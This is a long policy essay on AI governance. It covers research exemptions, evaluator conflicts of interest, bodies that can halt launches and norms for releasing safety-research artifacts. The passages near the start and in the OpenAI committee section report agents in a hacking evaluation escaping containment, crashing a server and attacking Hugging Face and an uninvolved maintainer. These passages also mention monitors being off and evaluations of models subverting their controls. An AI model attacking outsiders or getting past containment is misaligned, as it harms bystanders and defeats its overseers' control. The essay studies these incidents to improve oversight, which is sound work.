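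The institute is one of the main outside scrutineers of AI companies, but it is much less clear who was scrutinising the institute. It investigated its own incident and published the results in October, for which it deserves credit. However, the maintainer had not agreed to take part and had no say in the safety precautions. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. Evaluators therefore can't rely on instructions to protect bystanders, so they have to restrict what the model can reach.

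### The case for research exemptions

Safety researchers often need to do things that would be reckless in a product, such as removing a model's safeguards to find out what it can do or rewarding it for finding ways to misbehave. A law that regulated these experiments like commercial releases would make it harder to discover the dangers the law is meant to prevent. For example, nobody could check compliance with the EU's new ban on systems that generate child abuse material if every attempt to test a system were illegal.

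The exception in California and New York also has a practical purpose. A large developer must say in its transparency report to what extent outside evaluators were involved in assessing the model. If giving those evaluators access counted as deployment, the report would be due before they had started. Developers could avoid the problem by inviting fewer outside evaluators, and the public would learn less.

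New paperwork would also burden small groups most. A university team with two doctoral students can't hire a compliance department the way OpenAI can. If both had to meet the same requirements, more of the research would move into the companies it is supposed to check.

These are good reasons for narrow exemptions, but they are less convincing as a defence of Article 2(8), which excludes nearly all work before release, regardless of who does it or why. The exclusion benefits independent researchers, but it also benefits a company that uses a very capable model internally for a year. A legislature can regulate internal use without burdening small groups, as the American laws do by setting thresholds for computing power and revenue that leave those groups out.

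Exemptions also don't give independent researchers access to models, which is what they most lack. None of these laws requires a company to let outsiders test its model. Anthropic reportedly did not give the UK institute Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September. It is unclear whether the July incident was related, but no exemption would have gotten the institute access.

### When a test can reach real people

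The argument for ending an exemption is that it is justified only while the risk stays with people who accepted it. A company's researchers know they are working with an experimental model, and outside testers have agreed to try it. Hugging Face's customers and the maintainer of the software project had not accepted any risk, and it made no difference to them whether the agents that attacked them belonged to a product or an experiment.

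The EU already accepts part of this argument by keeping real-world testing under the Act. But its rule is designed for developers who choose to test on the public. OpenAI thought its agents were isolated, so a duty triggered by a decision to expose outsiders would never have applied, and waiting until outsiders were actually exposed would have been too late.

It would be better to ask beforehand whether a system could seriously harm outsiders if its containment failed. A hacking evaluation with any route to the internet would meet this test, while an experiment on whether a chatbot flatters its users would not. When a system meets the test, its developer could keep its exemption from product rules, such as the transparency report, but would have to get someone independent to check the containment first.

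This would have drawbacks. Realistic hacking tests are harder to build without an internet connection, and a small evaluator may not be able to afford its own secure environment. A bad check could also give false confidence by missing flaws like the one OpenAI's agents used, which nobody had known about. But the state alleges more than 80 losses of control, so an independent checker would at least have had many warning signs to ask about.

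The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. This supports OpenAI's complaint that it was not alone, but also makes it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

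California's lawsuit could make companies more reluctant to keep such logs, because the state is using incidents that OpenAI acknowledged as evidence against the company. A company with worse records would have had less to hand over. Aviation regulators face the same problem and partly solve it by limiting penalties for pilots who promptly report their own mistakes. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but doesn't limit penalties for companies that report. Many of the most useful incidents to learn from are also too minor for the law to require a report.

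## Separation between research and product inside organisations

AI laws leave most decisions before a release to the developer, so it matters who inside the company can refuse to run a test or launch a model. An institutional firewall is a rule or structure that keeps commercial interests from deciding research questions, or research interests from deciding commercial ones. Firewalls differ in what they separate, and each kind has a familiar way of failing.

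| What it separates | Example of a rule | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Money | An evaluator's fee does not depend on its findings | The client rewards a kind report later, with other business |
| Staff | Researchers do not work on the product | Both groups answer to the same chief executive |
| Information | Evaluators may not pass a client's secrets to colleagues who sell things | People change teams and remember what they saw |
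| Ownership | A non-profit controls the company | The same people sit on both boards |
| Power to decide | A committee can halt a release | Nobody tells the committee about the problem |

A firewall between research and product has an effect only if someone can use it to refuse something, so it helps to ask who can refuse, what they can refuse, and whether they ever have. A record without refusals is hard to interpret, because managers may have learned not to propose what a committee would reject, or the committee may approve everything.

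### How Apollo divided itself

In December 2024, Apollo Research was still looking for donors who would commit seven figures a year, and said that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). In January 2026 it left its fiscal sponsor, which had been its legal host, and became a public benefit corporation. It said that a non-profit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its research and evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). The venture firm 50Y led the first round of investment. Donors still support Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

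Apollo Research set up a separate team for its monitoring product, Watcher, and promised to keep expanding its research as well. However, its *About Apollo* page lists the chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under both "Leadership" and "Monitoring & Product". A researcher who thinks the product is taking too many people therefore has to appeal to someone whose job includes the product.

Apollo's board offers some protection. Its third and sixth seats are reserved for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher. He has one of three votes now and would have one of five if the board grows to five. A sixth seat would add a second mission director, giving the two of them a third of the votes. The other directors can outvote the mission directors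 at each of these sizes, and Apollo has not announced that mission directors have a veto. A mission director can ask awkward questions or resign in public, which would hurt a company that depends on its reputation, but cannot block a sale alone.

Apollo also had to transfer its research from the non-profit to the new company. Donations had helped fund that research, so a low price would have benefited investors at the donors' expense. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property, and the company bought it at the assessed value. This is much better than letting the founders set the price, although Apollo did not disclose the firm or the price in its announcement. Valuation is also difficult at this stage. A monitoring method with no customers may look nearly worthless, yet investors wanted to put more money into Apollo than it would accept.

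Apollo had not decided what to do with the non-profit, but said the remaining funds would go to work that fits its mission, such as building up the field of evaluations. It says it had publicly discussed a possible change of form since 2023 and had been open about it with foundations. Its donors could therefore consider this before giving. By contrast, many contributors to FrontierMath learned of OpenAI's role only after writing their questions.

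### When an evaluator also sells a monitor

Apollo Research published its conflict-of-interest rules two months before it became a company. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks clients to pay the market rate and never accepts payment that depends on its findings. Beyond these fees, it refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in such an organisation stays out of its evaluation. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its results.

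These rules deal well with the obvious ways to buy a favourable report. They don't cover a developer that hires Apollo to assess its models and might also buy Watcher, because a purchase is neither a grant nor an investment. Even if the evaluation fee is fixed, the later sale can depend in practice on whether the evaluation pleased the client. Recusal doesn't help much either, because the interest belongs to Apollo itself, and everyone who owns part of Apollo shares it.

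The conflict of interest could bias a report in either direction. Apollo might understate a developer's problems to win it as a customer, or overstate the flaws in the developer's own monitors to sell it better ones.

Apollo is now close to this position with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Among other things, they will assess whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to give the team access to its monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems have flagged. Apollo also advertises Watcher at the top of the page announcing the pilot.

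OpenAI has its own monitors, and there is no public sign that it buys Watcher. But after studying OpenAI's monitors for four months, the team will go back to a company that sells a competing one.

The terms Mowshowitz quotes protect Apollo's findings from interference by OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These terms don't protect readers from Apollo's own commercial interest. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually keep people from moving between certain jobs for a set time. To address Apollo's commercial interest, the cooling-off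 periods would need to cover moves from the assessment team to Watcher as well as to OpenAI.

Financial auditors had the same problem. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for Enron. After Enron collapsed, the US Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including the design of their financial information systems. A monitor for AI agents is fairly similar to such a system, since it is one of the controls that an assessor has to judge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that many of its principles build on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. But a similar ban could leave AI developers short of assessors, since the people best able to judge monitors often build them.

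Another of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire, has a conflict of interest over ownership. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. The refusal is good evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that it knows might offer that much to buy it.

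### Who can stop a launch

The large developers have given the power to refuse to quite different bodies.

| Body | What it can refuse | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The release of a model, or a release without extra safety measures | Two formal requests for delay |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | A place on the board for the directors it selects | Chose a majority of the board |
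| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, with the chief executive | Training or release that fails the company's scaling policy | Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 under the policy |
| Google DeepMind's review councils | Projects and launches that they find too risky | Google does not publish a record of refusals |

### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal power. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the concessions Delaware's attorney general obtained in return for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. Under those terms, the committee can demand safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot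 sit on the company's board. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and says he reported no pushback. The reasons for the delays and their details are not public, so the committee may have stopped something dangerous or merely waited for a missing test. The lack of pushback could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

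In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but many employees owned valuable stakes in the company and investors wanted him back. A committee with the power to delay a model's release may likewise be unable to enforce a decision that the rest of the company strongly opposes.

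Less formal checks have also failed. A repost of TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that a witness named Campbell described how GPT-4 reached users in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. The launch went ahead without anyone having to overrule the board. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk but wanted the company to set a strong precedent.

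### The committee and the Hugging Face attack

The committee's record is weakest on internal testing. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a hacking evaluation on 27 June 2026, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI repaired before resuming its hacking evaluations three days later. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved. The agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

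Someone could have said no on 27 June or before the tests resumed. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee on either occasion. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation.

The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release. But a veto over releases comes too late to prevent an accident during testing, and the committee can't intervene earlier unless it hears about problems as they happen. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the commercial company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". The campaign considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, so its verdicts on OpenAI's compliance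 deserve some caution. But much of its evidence comes from sworn testimony and OpenAI's own publications.

OpenAI's written rules have also changed. Its older Preparedness Framework covers models that it uses only internally. In May 2026 it published a second framework, meant to satisfy laws in California and the EU. The campaign describes this second framework as weaker and largely limited to models released outside the company. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not followed its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. The committee can still refuse a release that OpenAI's rules would permit, but a weaker framework makes each refusal harder to justify because the committee has to rely on its own judgement and can't point to a rule.

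In August 2026, OpenAI paused some training and evaluation after tests suggested that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Such a pause sets a developer back more than a late launch. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of such concerns. Public accounts describe the pause as the company's decision and do not show that the committee required it.

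The next month the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. Until then, Kolter had been the only director of the non-profit who did not also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had until late October to add a second such director. Christiano attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used to train ChatGPT.

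In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 15% over the next three years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the wider industry was on track to make this risk acceptable, and that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices. He also asked outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but two unexplained delays give outsiders little to verify.

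### Anthropic's Trust and scaling officer

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five people who have no financial stake in the company and can select and remove a growing share of its directors. The Trust has no direct say over any model. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, presented it as an attempt to adjust corporate governance to the risks of AI. They had worked on the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, so their account is informed but not independent.

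Anthropic reported that directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of its board when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined. This gave the Trust the influence its designers intended. There is no publicly known case, however, of the Trust removing a director or of its directors blocking a release. Critics point out that an unpublished agreement with investors may limit what these directors can do, including whether they can dismiss the chief executive.

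In January 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge, became an Anthropic trustee. Later that year the company announced that he would join it as its first Chief Global Affairs Officer. A salaried executive can hardly be a financially disinterested trustee, so he presumably had to leave the Trust to take the job. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But if trustees can expect to become executives, they have a reason to please the company even when they own no shares.

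The person closest to decisions about models is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough to proceed, and had to tell the board and the Trust first. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, became the officer that month. Under the policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections against theft and misuse because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons.

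That decision made a release safer without stopping it. The officer is also a senior executive with a large stake in the company's success, so this arrangement does more to assign responsibility than to create separation. Its one practical advantage over the Trust and OpenAI's committee is that the officer works at the company full-time and should hear of problems early. The Trust's directors are likely to know less, though they might be more willing to refuse a release.

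### Google DeepMind's councils

In April 2025, Google DeepMind described two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by the co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from very capable systems. Google's safety framework also requires an internal governance body to approve the safety case before the company makes a model with certain dangerous capabilities generally available.

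All of these people work for Google, and outsiders cannot tell how often they refuse anything. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make it more independent of Google, but the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

Commercial interests have gained influence over what Google DeepMind's researchers publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced tougher vetting of research papers and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Here the separation between research and product has failed less conspicuously than in a rushed launch, because people outside the company rarely notice when a paper comes out late or not at all.

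### When separation gets in the way

A strict separation of staff would have made Fable 5 less safe. Anthropic says that in the month before the launch, it moved people from various teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards against hacking. The safeguards held up fairly well against outside attackers, and before the export controls ended, Anthropic largely closed the bypass that had worried the US government. People with different specialities seem to have achieved a great deal in a short time.

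The evidence is limited, since nobody knows how the original team would have done with a few more months. Anthropic didn't say which teams lost people, and if they came from longer-term safety research, the launch took effort away from that work, a loss that doesn't appear in the results. The new arrivals were also working towards a release date, which made them poorly placed to judge whether the release should happen. Anthropic could have mixed the teams and still asked somebody with no part in the launch to decide whether the safeguards were good enough.

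OpenAI tried the opposite arrangement. In July 2023 it created a separate "superalignment" team to work on controlling much more capable systems, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and complained publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had lost out to products. The promise reserved resources for the team, but nobody outside OpenAI's management could enforce it, and a team is easy to cut when no product needs its work.

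Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the Musk trial for The Verge, reported that about 200 people now work on safety at OpenAI, in several teams. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the research of two dissolved teams, one on superalignment and one on AGI readiness. The research dropped in such a reorganisation is likely to be the part that doesn't help any current product.

Barriers to information can also hurt safety work. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the company's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they believed they had stayed within their mandates when dealing with outside groups. They argued that sudden dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to work with independent safety organisations, and asked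 OpenAI to state clearly how employees may do so.

This is one side's account of a disputed dismissal, and a company has good reasons to control who shares its secrets. But their request is sensible whoever was right. If employees don't know where an information barrier is, cautious ones will also avoid the harmless conversations that outside evaluators depend on to learn what to look for. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, was a founding member of Apollo, which now assesses OpenAI, so the people on either side of these barriers often know each other well.

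### Kolter, Hendrycks and Christiano

Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests OpenAI's models. The commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice published keep him off the commercial company's board, but they do not address a chair whose firm does business with OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to maintain conflict-of-interest policies but, according to Not For Private Gain, has not disclosed their details. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether he steps aside when the committee discusses Gray Swan's results. Fortune (2025) described a panel of four, so if he had stepped aside, three people would have been left to decide.

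As chair, he might avoid delaying a model because that could annoy a customer of his firm, or demand more testing because that could bring the firm work. There is no evidence that either incentive has influenced him, and the two formal delays are slight evidence that the first has not.

The campaign raises a similar concern about David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to profile on its website. Customers share some of the public's interest in safety, since neither group wants a faulty product, but they may also want the next model soon.

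In 2024 Dan Hendrycks had a potential conflict of interest. He directed the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors. He also held a stake in the company Gray Swan, and opponents of the bill argued that he could profit from the demand it would create. In July he announced that he would divest his stake and remain an unpaid adviser. The governor vetoed the bill that September. Hendrycks had supported AI regulation well before Gray Swan launched, so the stake is a poor explanation for his views. But it gave opponents an easy way to avoid discussing the bill, and divesting was the simplest remedy.

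Christiano chose to recuse himself from part of his other job, as a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of everything related to OpenAI there, and out of all model evaluations. The rule is clear, and others can check it, at least inside the government. But it means the government can no longer use him to evaluate models, which is one of the things he knows most about.

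### Evaluators that take no fees

METR avoids some of Apollo's problems because it does not sell a monitor. It also has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Donations pay for most of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms for a six-week pilot that began in early December. OpenAI pays for computing power, equipment and desk space, but does not pay Transluce or its staff.

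| Organisation | Payment from the developers it assesses | Commercial interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Generally asks for market-rate fees, whatever the findings | Could sell its monitor to the same developers |
| METR | No fees; has accepted free access and computing credits | No product to sell |
| Transluce | No fees from OpenAI for this pilot; OpenAI covers computing | Non-profit that maintains a free tool |
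| AVERI | Does not assess developers | One of its funders insures AI companies |

A developer can still influence an evaluator that refuses its fees. OpenAI must approve the staff whom Transluce sends and decides what else they may see. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. It can report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings. This gives the committee a source of information independent of the company's managers, which it seems to have lacked before the Hugging Face attack.

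In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every three months, and a clear way to escalate problems. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo lasts four months and its pilot with Transluce lasts six weeks, although OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

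Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, thinks companies shouldn't be left to decide how outsiders check them. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) describes AVERI, the non-profit Brundage launched in January 2026 to promote audits and develop standards for them. AVERI does not plan to conduct audits itself. This separation is useful because an organisation that writes standards and also sells audits could write the standards to suit its own services.

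In a joint paper, Brundage and more than 30 other specialists propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. Level 1 resembles today's outside testing, with limited access to the company. Level 4 would be reliable enough to support an international treaty. Brundage expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new companies, to do the audits, and hopes that large customers, insurers and investors will demand them even if governments do not.

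AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal by its launch. Its funders included the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems and writes standards for them, and current and former employees of leading AI developers, though not executives. The insurer would benefit if audits became common but would lose money on a careless one, so its interests are fairly well aligned with accurate results. The employees may simply want more accountability, as Brundage believes.

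Audits would still need a rule about who chooses and pays the auditor. If the developer does both, an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee is fixed in advance and it sells nothing else. Having an insurer hire the auditor would reduce this problem, because the insurer has to pay when the auditor misses something. Auditors are also scarce, as Kahn notes, because few people have the necessary mix of technical and governance skills, and the companies they would audit often lure them away with lucrative offers.

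## Norms for moving from research to product

Auditors need a standard to check a company against, but most developers' commitments about research artifacts are too vague to serve as one. Navaie has proposed a code of eight principles for safety research, including openness, independent checks and red-teaming, but leaves the move from research to deployment to future work. Six norms would cover much of that move. Each responds to a documented case in which something went wrong or was impossible to check.

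A hypothetical sale helps to test these norms. A university team has 12,000 prompts that made commercial chatbots give dangerous answers. About 300 volunteers wrote the prompts after the team said the project would make chatbots safer. A foundation paid for the work. The team has described the project in a paper but hasn't published the prompts. A company that sells security testing for chatbots now offers $400,000 for exclusive rights to them.

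### Put the commitment in a form someone can enforce

Limits on an artifact's use should be written terms that a named party can enforce, and they should bind the maker as well as the users. OpenAI's promise to Epoch AI not to train on FrontierMath was only verbal. A written clause could have defined what counted as training and what Epoch AI could claim if OpenAI broke the promise.

A maker who wants to share an artifact widely can release it under a behavioural-use licence, which allows most uses, including commercial ones, but forbids specified conduct. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) argued that ethical guidelines are hard to enforce, whereas licence terms give the maker grounds to sue. They saw licences as a milder alternative to withholding a model. Several of the researchers belonged to an initiative that promotes such licences.

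Anthropic released HH-RLHF under the MIT licence and asked people not to use the data to train more harmful models. A licence that restricted such use would have made this request a condition while still letting companies build products with the data.

The main burden of a public licence falls on the artifact's maker. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that licensors must work out how to detect breaches and be prepared to go to court or arbitration. A university team can hardly do that for strangers all over the world. People who reuse an artifact also rarely keep its AI-specific licence, and copyright may not cover the data. A public licence would therefore do little to stop someone determined to misuse the artifact.

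These objections are much weaker against a contract with one known buyer. The university could let the company use the attacks only on systems whose owners have agreed, forbid it to pass them on, and set the damages for each breach in advance, so that nobody has to prove a loss. Courts often refuse to enforce such a sum if it is out of proportion to the likely harm. To bind the university as well, the foundation could reserve the right to reclaim its grant if the university sells the data on looser terms.

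### Say in advance what would justify wider release

When a maker restricts an artifact, it should publish the conditions for wider access and name who will judge whether they have been met. If Anthropic had done this for Mythos Preview, outsiders could have compared its test results with those conditions when Fable 5 came out.

Navaie describes a procedure for such decisions, in which a committee reviews each restriction. The committee includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and normally an outside expert on the subject. The members fill in a form on who could misuse the artifact and how, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether other precautions would work, how much to disclose, and when to reconsider. An incomplete form is itself a reason not to approve the restriction. The members sign a public log entry under their own names. If someone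 challenges the decision, a new committee reviews it, and at least half of its members must not have taken part in the original decision.

The committee chooses from a "disclosure ladder" with four levels, which would apply to the attack data roughly as follows.

| Level | What the researchers release | The team's 12,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Data, code and results | Every prompt |
| Public with redactions | The same, without the dangerous details | Types of attack and success rates, but no working prompts |
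| Controlled access | Sensitive material, for vetted outsiders on agreed terms | Working prompts, for chatbot developers and approved researchers |
| Delayed release | A notice and the reasons now, the material later | Each prompt once developers have fixed the weakness |

The team could combine the last three levels. *CIPHER* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar plan for software that rebuilds published attacks on image generators. The researchers would release the core software to everyone but screen the working attacks. They would either remove the dangerous parts of the riskiest attacks or share those attacks only with verified academics. They don't specify who decides. Sharing only with academics would also exclude the company in the example, which may be better placed than most academics to protect chatbots.

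A maker can reasonably object that it doesn't know the right test in advance. Models and attacks change quickly, and a maker that commits to a test that becomes outdated may release something too early or hold it back for no good reason. But it can nearly always say who will judge the results, even if it can't yet set a threshold. The judge could then revise the test and publish the reasons, but only before anyone has seen the results. Reviews would still take experts' time, and publishing the conditions would give competitors some idea of the maker's timetable.

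In the example, the team could promise to publish each prompt after it and some simple variations have failed against the current version of every affected chatbot. A security researcher with no stake in the sale would run the tests.

### Review the artifact again when its use changes

When an artifact gets a new purpose, a new class of users or much more power to cause harm, someone independent should review it before the change goes ahead. Before Anthropic launched Claude, the reviewer would have had to establish whether the principles its researchers had chosen for their constitutional AI experiments were ready for public use.

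Researchers now face most of the formal questions about misuse when they publish. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with each paper, and one item covers safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) released code for training one language model to attack another. They answered "not applicable" to that item, on the grounds that the methods were already public and posed no high risk.

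That is a fair point about the methods, but Zheng and colleagues also presented RedRFT as a way to make them easier to run and compare, so a reviewer would want to know how much easier it makes an attack. On the question about licences, they answered "yes" and listed some software libraries but named no licences, although the guidance asks for one for each asset and the benchmark draws on two existing datasets. A company that wanted to build RedRFT into a product would have to look up the licence terms itself. Even perfect answers would describe the artifact only as it was on the day of submission.

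Biologists have more experience with continuing review, because research on a dangerous virus can help people make either a vaccine or a weapon. The current American rules are in the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of several listed ways and could seriously harm society. If a project could potentially have such results, it goes through several checks:

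1. The lead researcher declares the risk in writing.
2. A committee at the researcher's institution, with at least five experts and no conflicts of interest, helps to assess risks and benefits and plan precautions.
3. An independent federal body makes a recommendation to the funding agency, if possible within 90 days.
4. The institution's committee checks the project at least once a year.
5. If the research or its context changes in a way that raises the risk, the researcher stops and tells the committee and the funder.

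Researchers who fail to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years. A federal body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared no such risk. Researchers who answer "not applicable" on a conference checklist face no comparable audit or penalty.

The process is too new to have much of a record. It replaces a 2024 policy, according to a notice of the same title from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported in July that implementation was due in mid-November, and agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. An earlier suspension of potentially dangerous projects continues until the guidance and the review bodies are in place.

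*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones depend on the research's possible consequences. AI reviewers would probably have to do the same, because any list of dangerous datasets would soon be out of date. But it is harder to know what consequence-based rules cover. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that scientists, including some who want tighter regulation, worry that the policy's wording is too vague. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that investing in safe facilities and training would be better than prohibiting research that helps people detect and treat disease.

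The policy also leaves out most AI work, because it prohibits purely computational research only when a foreign country, institution or person on an official list of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of federal agencies will monitor the use of AI in biology instead. The policy's main rules don't cover private research for now, so a similar system for AI would miss most of the companies that buy or build on safety research.

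The microbiologists' objection applies to AI too. If every small change triggered a review, researchers would spend much of their time filling in forms, and some would stop reporting changes. It would help to require review only for a sale, a new class of users, or a new ability to carry out attacks automatically. The company's offer would involve at least the first two. If the company also plans to train a model on the team's data to invent new attacks, the reviewers need to consider what that model could do, because they would learn little about it from checking the original 12,000 prompts.

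### Tell contributors and funders before they contribute

People who give work, data or money to a research project should know beforehand who might profit from it and how. If Epoch AI had told all of FrontierMath's contributors at the start that an AI company was paying for the benchmark, some might have declined or asked for more money, and the rest would have had little reason to complain later.

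Under the NeurIPS guidance, authors who release something new should discuss whether and how they obtained consent from the people whose material they used. But people who consent to research don't necessarily consent to a sale. For example, the crowdworkers whose attacks Anthropic released under the MIT licence, which permits sale, may have agreed only to research.

Researchers often can't predict how others will use their work, and people would soon stop reading a general warning about "possible commercial use". But researchers can tell contributors which uses they already plan and which are only possible. They can also let each contributor choose whether to allow research use only, allow any lawful use, or be asked again later. This takes more record-keeping, and a project may lose some volunteers.

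The university team didn't offer that choice, so it has to ask now. Suppose 210 of the 300 volunteers agree to the sale, 30 refuse and 60 don't reply. The team shouldn't treat silence as consent, because the volunteers were told only about safety research. If each volunteer wrote about the same number of prompts, the team can sell about 8,400. The team also needs to tell the foundation, which may have funded the project on the understanding that everyone would benefit.

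### Keep a responsible steward

Someone should remain responsible for an artifact's versions, corrections and withdrawal as long as people rely on it. Many developers had already trained models on HH-RLHF when Chehbouni and colleagues audited it. A steward with a public page for errors and a list of known users could have told many of those developers what the audit found.

Navaie's standard of stewardship requires researchers to give each release a version number and a permanent identifier, specify the software needed to use it, record its licence and origin, and state who maintains it. Navaie scored eight well-known papers on this and the other principles, giving 0 if a practice was absent, 1 if it was partial and 2 if it met the standard. The papers on human preferences included the InstructGPT and constitutional AI papers.

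| Research area | Papers | Openness | Reporting, funding and corrections | Independent checks | Stewardship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on preferences | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
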